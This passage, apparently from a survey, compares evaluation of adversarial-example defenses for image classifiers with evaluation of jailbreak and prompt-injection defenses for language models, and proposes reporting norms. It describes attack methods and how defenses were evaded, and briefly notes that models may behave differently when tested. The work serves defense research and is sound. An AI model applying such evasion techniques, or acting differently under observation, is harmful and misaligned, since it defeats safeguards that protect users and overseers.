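Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo x as a cat. An adversarial example is an image x′ that looks almost the same as x but gets a different label. Researchers usually define "almost the same" by setting a limit, ε, on how much any pixel value may change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos, the usual limit is 8/255 (about 3%) of the range from black to full brightness, a change people can barely see.

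The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires access to the classifier's weights. It starts at or near x and repeats this step:

x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)))

L is the loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and α is the step size. Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

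Papers in this field usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Higher numbers therefore indicate a stronger defense, unlike with attack success rates. An undefended classifier can label 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly but almost none under a PGD attack.

### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported a defense that cut attack success from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. The method trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores, or logits, by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. Once trained, the second network skips this division.

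The second network compensates for the division by learning logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average with T = 100, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. They changed the original attack slightly, mainly by dividing the logits by T again. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, these changes raised the attack's success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on a network without distillation, so the defense had added no security.

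Large logits can stop an attack without making the classifier safer. Suppose a classifier gives a photo logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Its probability for "cat" is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the remaining 12%, which is enough to guide an attack.

Multiplying both scores by 100 for every image leaves the larger score larger, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But the remaining probability is now about e^−200, or 10^−87, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. An attacker can get the gradient back by dividing the scores by 100.

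Papernot and colleagues noticed that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10^30, and they explained their results this way. The smaller gradients did make the attack fail, but the adversarial examples still existed.

In July 2016, the same month that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also withstood a second existing attack. The two results are compatible because neither of the existing attacks took distillation into account. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded 100% of the time with or without distillation.

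### Ten detectors, nine defenses and thirteen more

Some researchers then tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten such detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. One of the six had caught 99% of the examples made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade it, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

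Another detector worked on MNIST because the pixels along the border of an ordinary image are almost always exactly zero, and existing attacks changed them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts seem to have learned similar shortcuts from their datasets.

The most robust of the ten detectors switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that their loss function varied too much in scale for gradient descent to work well. With a new one, they succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on an undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible. If they had stopped after the first attempt,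 they could have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning their design deprived the attacker of useful gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

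One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense to get its output but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. Another defense randomly resizes and pads each image, which makes the gradient random too. Its developers had called an attack covering many random choices "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

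By 2020, most developers were testing their own defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Two of the papers had no adaptive test and a third had no explicit one, but nearly all the others had attempted one. All thirteen defenses turned out to be much weaker than claimed.

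The table shows robust accuracy for some of the defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies. The datasets and limits on the attacker differ, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Defense | Re-evaluated | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations such as cropping and patching | 2018 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
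| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | About 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference with adversarial training | 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

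Nicholas Carlini co-wrote every re-evaluation described so far in this section, as well as the study by Nasr and colleagues, so much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. That is little reason to doubt the findings, because Tramèr and colleagues released their code, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results. The developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

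### Why adaptive tests failed

Some of the defenses in the 2020 study were first tested with attacks that stopped too early. The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its developers ran PGD for only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Adding three restarts from random points lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to zero. Most of the drop therefore came from better settings for an attack the developers had already used.

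Other attacks had the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each label. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label decides whether to accept the image. The developers' attack also tried to raise the scores of other detectors, which play no part in the decision. Attacking one detector at a time lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

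The developers also misread warning signs. The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every photo into the same plain gray square, so no classifier could get more than about 10% of ten equally common labels right. The attack must therefore have been failing. But the developers had cited the accuracy curve that included this result as evidence that their defense wasn't hiding gradients, because accuracy fell quickly as the limit grew.

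On an adversarially trained model, the adaptive attack in the Mixup Inference paper did only slightly better than an attack that ignored the defense. Tramèr and colleagues consider such a result a warning sign, because knowing the defense should almost always help the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack on Progent has the same problem.

### Guidelines, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack failing even with no limit on how much it can change the input. They warned that the list might be incomplete. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began treating the list as a sufficient test, and finds that some defenses hide gradients without showing the listed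 signs.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues asked for stated threat models and adaptive attacks. They also gave a scientific reason to care about robustness even where there is no attacker. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary images, but small changes to those images can make it do worse than the least informed person. They concluded that measuring robustness can show a kind of progress that measuring accuracy on ordinary images does not.

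Guidelines still leave developers to tune their own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could still get misleading results. Croce and Hein's solution, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The other two use different methods, one of which needs no gradients.

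One of the PGD versions also has a loss function that large logits can't distort:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z_other is the highest score among the other labels. z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 still gives −0.5, so the trick in the cat-and-dog example no longer hides the gradient.

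Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues are more skeptical of automation. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a useless defense that stops it. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while the handmade attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors.

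*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that combines both approaches by scoring every model with AutoAttack and letting anyone submit a better attack. The table shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. RobustBench restricts entries that use randomness or run an optimization loop inside the classifier, because such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust.

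The defense MeanSparse shows why the RobustBench leaderboard needs outside attacks. On CIFAR-100, it scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, about two points more than any other model near the top of the table. An attack adapted to its design reduced this to 42.25%, which moved it to second place. The drop was far smaller than was typical in 2018 or 2020.

### Did the new norms work?

The norms changed how developers test their defenses. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses with adaptive tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. But all thirteen defenses they examined failed, which shows that developers can run an adaptive attack without running a good one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't show that every defense from those years was weak.

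Adversarial training is the main defense that held up. It trains the network on adversarial examples made during training, by approximately solving

min over θ of the average of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

The inner maximization finds the worst change δ that the attacker may make to image x with correct label y. The outer minimization finds the network weights θ that do best against that change. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked the best-known version of adversarial training and could reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 47%, which was consistent with its developers' claims. It was one of two defenses in their study that did not hide gradients.

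Five of the defenses in the table combine adversarial training with another defense. Four of them were less robust than adversarial training alone, and the fifth, Mixup Inference, added only 1.4 percentage points to its base model's 42.5%. Thermometer encoding did worse because its network was trained against a weak attack, so it learned to resist that attack but remained vulnerable to stronger ones. The same is probably true of ME-Net, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign may have failed for a similar reason.

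Robust accuracy has since improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, the top model in a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website scores 71.07%, though the copy seems to date from around 2024 and newer models may do better. On CIFAR-100, the top model in RobustBench's own table scores 42.66%. These models correctly label 93.27% and 75.22% of unaltered images, respectively, and both used 50 million synthetic images in training.

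The increase from 47% to 71% in about six years is real progress, and AutoAttack makes it much more credible than the claims of 2018. The norms probably helped by discouraging defenses that only hid gradients, although more training data and larger networks also contributed. But the leading CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the tiny photos when an attacker can make nearly invisible changes to them.

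Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but notes that it includes no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds them and finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones did, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

### The two fields side by side

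The table compares typical practice. Individual papers in both fields differ.

| | Adversarial examples | Jailbreaks and prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes to the input | A small, fixed amount per pixel | Usually any text |
| Success criterion | The label is wrong | A judge finds the answer harmful, or code detects a forbidden action |
| Best automated attack | Gradient attacks | Search or reinforcement learning with a language model |
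| Role of humans | Design the attack and let it run | Also write attacks themselves, often better than programs do |
| Cost | Several thousand runs of a small network per image | Up to 800 agent runs per scenario for a search, or 256,000 queries for GCG |
| Shared leaderboard | RobustBench | Several benchmarks and contests, with no common procedure for defenses |
| False positives | Important for detectors; for other defenses, accuracy on ordinary images shows the loss | Need separate tests on harmless inputs, which many papers leave out |

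Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than evaluation in adversarial machine learning was a decade ago. They object to evaluations that reuse prompts or run general algorithms without adapting them to the defense.

This judgment is too harsh if the comparison is with 2015. The evaluation of defensive distillation also relied on an existing attack, and adaptive tests were still rare in 2017. Some of the ten detectors had been tested only on examples from weak attacks, much as many prompt filters have been tested only on old jailbreaks. RPO and Data Sentinel, by contrast, were tested adaptively, although the tests were weak.

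The criticism is much more convincing if the comparison is with 2020, when most developers of image defenses at least attempted an adaptive attack. The original evaluations of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked suggest that developers of language-model defenses had not kept up this habit, even though many of the lessons were available and several of the researchers who had taught them were still publishing.

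### Why language models are harder to evaluate

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the problems have also become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An image attack needs a limit on how much it can change the image, because the correct label depends on the image. If someone replaces a photo of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct label, so this is not an attack. A jailbreak doesn't need this limit, because instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Researchers therefore usually allow any text, which is more realistic but leaves them without a fixed set of inputs on which to compare defenses. They also have to exclude trivial cases, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that is already in the prompt.

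Gradients usually lead to strong attacks on images within the limit on pixel changes, but they are much less reliable for text. Rando and colleagues note that some of the best jailbreaks use role-play or long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss function. The failure of a well-tuned PGD attack is fairly good evidence that a simple image classifier is robust, but a person may still succeed against a language model after an automated attack fails, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

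Using a judge to grade a model's answers creates a problem that image classification didn't have. If a developer filters the answers with a classifier similar to the judge, the filter blocks the answers that the judge would have counted as harmful and lets through the harmful answers that both miss. Rando and colleagues point out that such a defense can get a near-perfect score without being effective.

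Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to advance the science should study narrower, formal problems, as research on small pixel changes did. For example, they could limit jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length. This would make results comparable and could allow guarantees like the one for erase-and-check, though these would have similar gaps. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the field has deliberately moved on from toy problems to real ones. They still consider demonstrations of attacks on real systems valuable, even when nobody can define the harm precisely.

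### Where the analogy fails

Hidden gradients are a less important cause of error for language models, because most of the strongest attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues didn't use gradients. The closest equivalent is a defense that gives the attacker no useful feedback, as in *RAISED*. As with the scaled logits, an attack's failure is then only weak evidence that no successful attack exists.

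Prompt injections in agents also resemble adversarial examples more than jailbreaks do, because an attack's success can often be measured directly, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The difficulty of defining harm is therefore a poor excuse for weak tests of agents, although attackers can choose their text as freely as they can in jailbreaks.

People disagree about whether jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples. Some argue that they should be, because an image classifier has to label every image correctly, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers and can refuse when in doubt. Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard even to specify what the model must never say, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Refusing more often also means refusing more harmless requests, as the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional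 Classifiers did.

A bigger difference is that developers can protect the system around a language model. An attack on an image classifier has succeeded once the classifier mislabels the photo, but when an agent's model follows a planted instruction, ordinary code can still block the payment or email, as designs such as CaMeL try to do. The image literature therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a filter or further training will make a model reliably secure, but much weaker reason to doubt that developers can limit what a fooled model can do.

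The attackers differ as well. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on any of the thirteen defenses, so those defenses had to withstand only researchers. Chatbots and agents also face people who profit from breaking them. Their providers can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and update the defense, but a test of a fixed image classifier doesn't measure the effect of these responses. They may make a weak defense adequate in practice, but a provider that relies on them has to test them too.

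## Which evaluation norms would make robustness claims trustworthy

Several researchers who exposed these problems have also proposed rules for avoiding them. Experience with image defenses suggests that rules alone are not enough. By 2020 most developers of those defenses were running adaptive attacks, but many of the attacks were poor. This section therefore considers which known failures each rule would have prevented.

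### What the guidelines ask for

The main demand is for stronger attacks. Jia and colleagues want developers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to their own defense, and to test many combinations of the user's task and the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic researchers also try to break their own new defenses by hand, since a defense's inventors are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They should make it easy for others to try too, by releasing the code and a simple way to send prompts. Companies should keep using human red teams and tell them how the defense works. Even if all these attacks fail, the evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

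For defenses that restrict an agent's actions, Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy. Under it, evaluators report attack success, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how much overhead the monitoring adds, and how often the agent asks the user for approval. Approval requests annoy users, and each one gives an attacker a chance to trick them into saying yes.

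Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what an attack success rate means before measuring it, using a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts, (s, D, C). The criterion s determines which replies count as successes, D is the distribution of goals that the claim covers, and C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and number of tries. The attack success rate then estimates how often attacks succeed, by criterion s, on goals drawn from D under conditions C. A precise definition can still be useless, as in their example of a criterion that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". They therefore also want evaluators to check that the test requests are harmful and to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

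Beyer and colleagues recommend using several common judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defense. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that, where possible, the final judge should be a different model from the one that guided the attack. It also warns that a judge and a human can report the same overall success rate while disagreeing about individual replies.

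Checking a hundred replies by hand is enough to expose a bad judge, but too few to support a claim that attacks succeed only 1% of the time. Suppose a judge reports a 1% success rate with one attempt per goal, and people read 50 of the replies it labeled failures and find no mistakes. Up to about 6% of the replies labeled failures could still be successes, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

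The remaining recommendations are about disclosure. Evertz and colleagues ask for the exact model version, access date, quantization level and generation settings, and for claims limited to the models tested. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, the audit of CASCADE, ends with a ten-item checklist that requires no new experiments:

1. how each possible decision counts toward the error rates, and how often the system made each one
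2. the share of inputs referred to people, and how many blocked inputs were really attacks
3. results for each source of test data, and the proportion of derived records
4. a baseline that sees only the formatting
5. the original of every derived record, with results for both
6. duplicates, and overlap with the detector's training or reference texts
7. evidence that each component was the intended one and received the right input
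8. whether earlier inputs affect later decisions
9. the score and threshold for every record
10. how the developers chose the threshold, and on which data

An evaluator can follow an evaluation norm and still draw the wrong conclusion. CASCADE compares inputs with 561 distinct reference texts, and 412 of them appeared word for word in its test set. Among attacks without a wrapper, it caught 92.41% of those that were also reference texts and 83.18% of the rest. Removing the affected records made the overlap look harmless, because the overall detection rate barely changed, from 94.77% to 94.94%. But most of the removed records were of the kind that CASCADE detected least often.

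### Where the recommendations conflict

Beyer and colleagues want standard attack implementations so that readers can compare papers, while Nasr and colleagues want attacks tailored to each defense and accept that the results can't rank the defenses. Evaluators can do both, as RobustBench does for image classifiers. They can run a standard attack at the usual settings for comparison, then a tailored one, and base any security claim on whichever attack succeeds more often.

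A single test can't easily compare models fairly and also measure how well each one resists attacks designed for it. To keep the comparison fair, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* excludes any model that its developers used to create or tune the attacks, because that model would face attacks optimized against it while its competitors would not. But the remaining models face only attacks built on other models, and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that these don't always transfer well. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who targets it directly.

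Recommendations about attack budgets are also in tension. Beyer and colleagues want comparisons to fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate, while Nasr and colleagues don't want evaluators to artificially restrict the attacker's computing power. Evaluators can satisfy both by publishing the success rate at several budgets, up to the largest they can run.

With fixed computing time, testing more goals means attacking each one less strongly. An evaluator with 40,000 queries can make 800 attempts at each of 50 goals or 80 attempts at each of 500. The first option is better for exposing a weak defense, since 50 goals are enough if most attacks succeed. But claiming an attack success rate below 1% requires about 300 goals with no successes, which takes 240,000 queries at 800 attempts each.

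The guidelines also differ on how binding they should be. Evertz and colleagues write that theirs are not a fixed checklist, while Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make reproducibility requirements mandatory. Requirements work best for things a reviewer can check directly, such as model versions and attempt budgets. Whether an attack was good enough is a matter of judgment, and RPO and Data Sentinel would both have passed a checkbox for "adaptive attack".

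### Testing the norms against known failures

The table applies the main norms to failures from earlier sections. The entries on cost and enforcement are rough judgments.

| Norm | A failure it would have caught | What it would have missed | Cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | HARD's adaptive tests covered only attacks in the user's message | Weak attacks within the stated limits | A paragraph | Reviewers |
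| Varied goals | StruQ's low rates rested mainly on one injected phrase | Attacks that imitate StruQ's special tokens | More runs | Reviewers, benchmark organizers |
| Best-effort adaptive attack | Spotlighting's developers discussed an adaptive attacker but never tested one | RPO and Data Sentinel, whose adaptive tests were too weak | Days of work, often hundreds of queries per goal | Reviewers, but only in part |
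| Outside attackers | The search failed in 31% of scenarios that people beat | The two-stage classifier system, which fell only after its bounty ended | Often tens of thousands of dollars in prizes | Companies, large customers |
| False positives at the same setting | The 2024 PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of harmless inputs | Prompt rewriting, which ruined answers with few refusals | Low, one run per harmless input | Reviewers, customers |
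| Validated judge | Translation attacks "succeeded" 96.0% or 2.7% of the time, depending on the judge | Errors on replies unlike those people checked | A few hours of reading | Reviewers |
| Matched attempts | Generation Exploitation got 392 tries and GCG got one | Attacks that are weak at every budget | Low if earlier replies were saved | Reviewers, benchmark organizers |
| Pinned versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate went from 4.6% to 16.1% between snapshots | Models that the provider later withdraws | Almost nothing | Conferences, through a form |
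| Released records | CASCADE's description named the wrong rule engine | A complete record of a weak attack | Low, plus a check for dangerous text | Conferences |

The norms that are easiest to adopt mostly catch errors of measurement and reporting. Running a best-effort adaptive attack would have prevented the largest errors. That norm is also the hardest to enforce, because a reviewer can see that a paper includes an adaptive attack but not how much effort went into it.

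One way to check an attack's strength is to run it on a defense that others have already broken. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* comes close by reporting static and adaptive results for seven earlier defenses. It reports a 2.5% success rate for PISmith against Meta SecAlign's method, while *SecPO* reports 95.1%. That gap would have given a reviewer good reason to ask for a stronger attack. None of the six main sets of guidelines explicitly requires this check, although it would be easy to run on any defense with public weights.

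Maple and colleagues point out that fuller reporting on the many attack variants researchers try takes almost no extra work. Anyone who publishes the best variant's success rate has already generated the data for all the others.

### Why researchers don't follow them already

Researchers who attack their own defense well may end up without a publishable paper, but some do it anyway. *CodeSentinel* (2026) introduces a three-layer system that looks for instructions hidden in code, and tests it with three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different component. One adds unusual but harmless code as a decoy, so that the system is less likely to examine the real attack. This lowered a detection score from 0.82 to 0.74. (The paper calls the score both F1 and AUROC, which are different measures.) Testing with these adaptive attacks is better than using only static ones, but an attack on every component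 at once might be more effective.

Testing someone else's defense is also less rewarding than inventing one. The USENIX Security conference invited replication papers for 2026, including ones that verify or refute earlier results. Its preliminary call for papers for 2027 lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes and gives no reason. Researchers who break many defenses can still publish that work as original research, as Nasr and colleagues did at the 2026 conference. A careful study that finds a defense works as claimed will be harder to publish. The conference also awards the Internet Defense Prize, funded by Meta, for working prototypes that help prevent attacks or defend against them. Such prototypes are sensible to reward, but a re-evaluation would rarely qualify.

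Beyer and colleagues write that academia also gives too little credit for maintaining shared attack software, and that researchers often find the existing toolkits inflexible or unreliable. Many therefore write their own code, which makes their results harder to compare.

Reviewers have little time to make up for this. In the first cycle for 2026, USENIX Security sent out early rejections six weeks after the submission deadline. Reviewers also don't have to read optional appendices, where authors often put the details of their attacks.

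Limited computing power is also an obstacle. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR, one of the more efficient attacks, can require 60 replies each from the target and the attacker model for every harmful request. At 500 tokens per reply, that means 60,000 forward passes, one per token, plus the judging. But limited computing power is a better reason to run small tests than to run only static ones. Jia and colleagues ran all their experiments, including the adaptive attacks, on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, partly by optimizing attacks for only 75 cases.

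Finally, publishing a strong attack may help criminals. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attack program, but argue that keeping it secret would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. USENIX lets authors withhold material that poses such a risk, but for 2027 it asks them to share that material confidentially with reviewers if they can. Researchers could also publish the verdict, score and number of attempts for each goal without the attack text. Outsiders could then recalculate the success rates, although they couldn't check whether the judge's verdicts were correct.

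### Conference rules and their effects

The strictest recent rules are about sharing code and data. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX Security rejects papers whose authors don't share their materials, even after conditional acceptance. It allows exceptions for licensing restrictions, confidentiality agreements and some ethical concerns, but still expects authors to share the rest. According to its *Submission instructions* for 2026, volunteers must confirm that each paper's materials are available, but checks that the code works and reproduces the results are optional.

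The optional checks are much less common. In June 2026, secartifacts' *Results*, a public list of the badges awarded for that year's conference, had 149 entries. All had the badge for availability, but only 44 (30%) had the one for reproduced results. The three entries with titles about jailbreaking language models or prompt injection had only the availability badge. Some checks may not have been finished by then. The list can't show how many papers complied with the sharing rule, because papers that shared nothing wouldn't be on it.

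These rules help by making it easier for outsiders to attack a published defense, but they don't require its authors to have attacked it well. USENIX also has separate guidance for 2027 on machine-learning papers, which lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among the relevant topics. Beyer and colleagues note that the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR have begun to include reproducibility in their reviewing guidelines. Beyer and colleagues want such guidelines written for each subfield, since researchers are less likely to take unrealistic or irrelevant requirements seriously.

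Public benchmarks can enforce some norms by refusing to list results that violate them. The next version of the MLCommons benchmark will check each candidate against a list of the models used to build or judge the attacks. It will match models by exact checkpoint rather than by the provider's name for them, which should help prevent the version confusion that Evertz and colleagues found in most papers.

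There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules has made adaptive testing more common or better. The few 2026 preprints that report adaptive attacks are encouraging, but nothing shows that the rules prompted them to do so.

### The case for current practice

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view, that many of these weaknesses are reasonable responses to practical limits. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring large test sets would slow research and exclude smaller laboratories. Small tests let researchers try more ideas, and they are sufficient when the effect is large. They also cite a study in which 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on a test of more than 15,000.

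This is a good argument for small tests of new ideas and for small studies that break defenses. It is much weaker support for claims of near-zero attack success rates. Testing on the 100 questions estimates an average over a fixed set, while an attacker looks for the cases where the defense fails. Small tests also create work for later researchers, who have to rerun all the earlier methods to make a fair comparison when every paper uses its own subset of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark include a small official subset for development, with the full set required for headline claims. They acknowledge that reviewers may start to accept the small subset as enough.

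Opponents also argue that harmful language may be too ambiguous for any objective measure, so imperfect automated judges are the only practical option. That may be true for many jailbreaks, but researchers can still read 100 replies themselves.

A more radical objection is that testing inputs and outputs may be the wrong approach. Models may learn to behave differently when they detect a test, so researchers might find out more by studying what happens inside them. Such research could eventually help, but a customer choosing a filter today needs to know how often attacks get past it.

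### The 1% claim, rewritten

The opening section described a hypothetical paper that claims its defense cuts attack success from 60% to 1%. Suppose the defense is a filter that protects an email assistant from instructions planted in incoming messages. The table shows how the developers could report their results in line with the norms, and what a small laboratory could do instead. All the numbers are invented.

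| Attack | Company, no filter | Company, with filter (95% interval) | Small laboratory, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack, one attempt | 60% | 1% (0.2–2.9%) | 0 of 50 goals |
| Fixed variants, no feedback | 85% | 9% (6–13%) | 3 of 50 goals |
| Adaptive search | 96% | 34% (29–40%) | 15 of 50 goals |
| People who did not build the filter | 30 of 30 goals | 21 of 30 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

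The company tests 300 goals of varied kinds and allows 100 attempts at each in the second and third rows. The small laboratory tests 50 goals with 50 attempts each. Comparing the second and third rows shows how much the attacker gains from feedback, since the number of attempts is the same in both.

The company's headline would be that its filter cut the success rate of an informed attacker with 100 attempts per goal from 96% to 34%, while flagging 0.3% of harmless emails. The original claim of "from 60% to 1%" is still in the first row, where it describes one published attack. The company would also report the following:

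- The attacker can send the user emails, knows how the filter works and can see whether each attempt succeeded, but can't see the filter's scores or write the user's request.
- The results apply to one dated snapshot of the model and one version of the filter, with the threshold fixed before testing.
- At that threshold, the filter flagged 12 of 4,000 harmless emails (95% interval 0.2–0.5%), and the assistant completed 79% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81% without the filter.
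- Code checked whether the assistant had carried out the attacker's goal. Two people read the records of 100 runs, half of them marked as successes, and found one mistake.
- The same search succeeded against an older filter that other researchers had already broken.
- The verdict, score and number of attempts for every goal are public, and outside researchers can request the attack texts.

The small laboratory would use an open model that nobody can withdraw. Two colleagues from another project could spend an afternoon attacking the filter, in place of paid outside testers. The laboratory could then release the filter with a simple page for trying it. It can keep the full test of 4,000 harmless emails, because each email needs only one pass through the filter. The three automated attacks, with and without the filter, would take at most 10,100 runs of the assistant. At ten seconds per run,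 that is about 28 hours on one machine, not counting the time to write the attacks. The company's version would take up to 120,600 runs, or about two weeks.

The simple adaptive attack succeeded on 15 of the small laboratory's 50 goals, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45% for its success rate. That interval is too wide to rank the filter against a similar one, but it does show that an informed attacker often gets through. The laboratory could claim that, on one small model, its filter stopped a published attack on all 50 goals and the adaptive attack on 35, but 50 goals are too few to establish that the true success rate of even the published attack is below 1%.

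Both versions still give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could do. They also look less impressive than "from 60% to 1%", so developers will have little reason to publish them unless reviewers and customers prefer a well-tested 34% to a poorly tested 1%.
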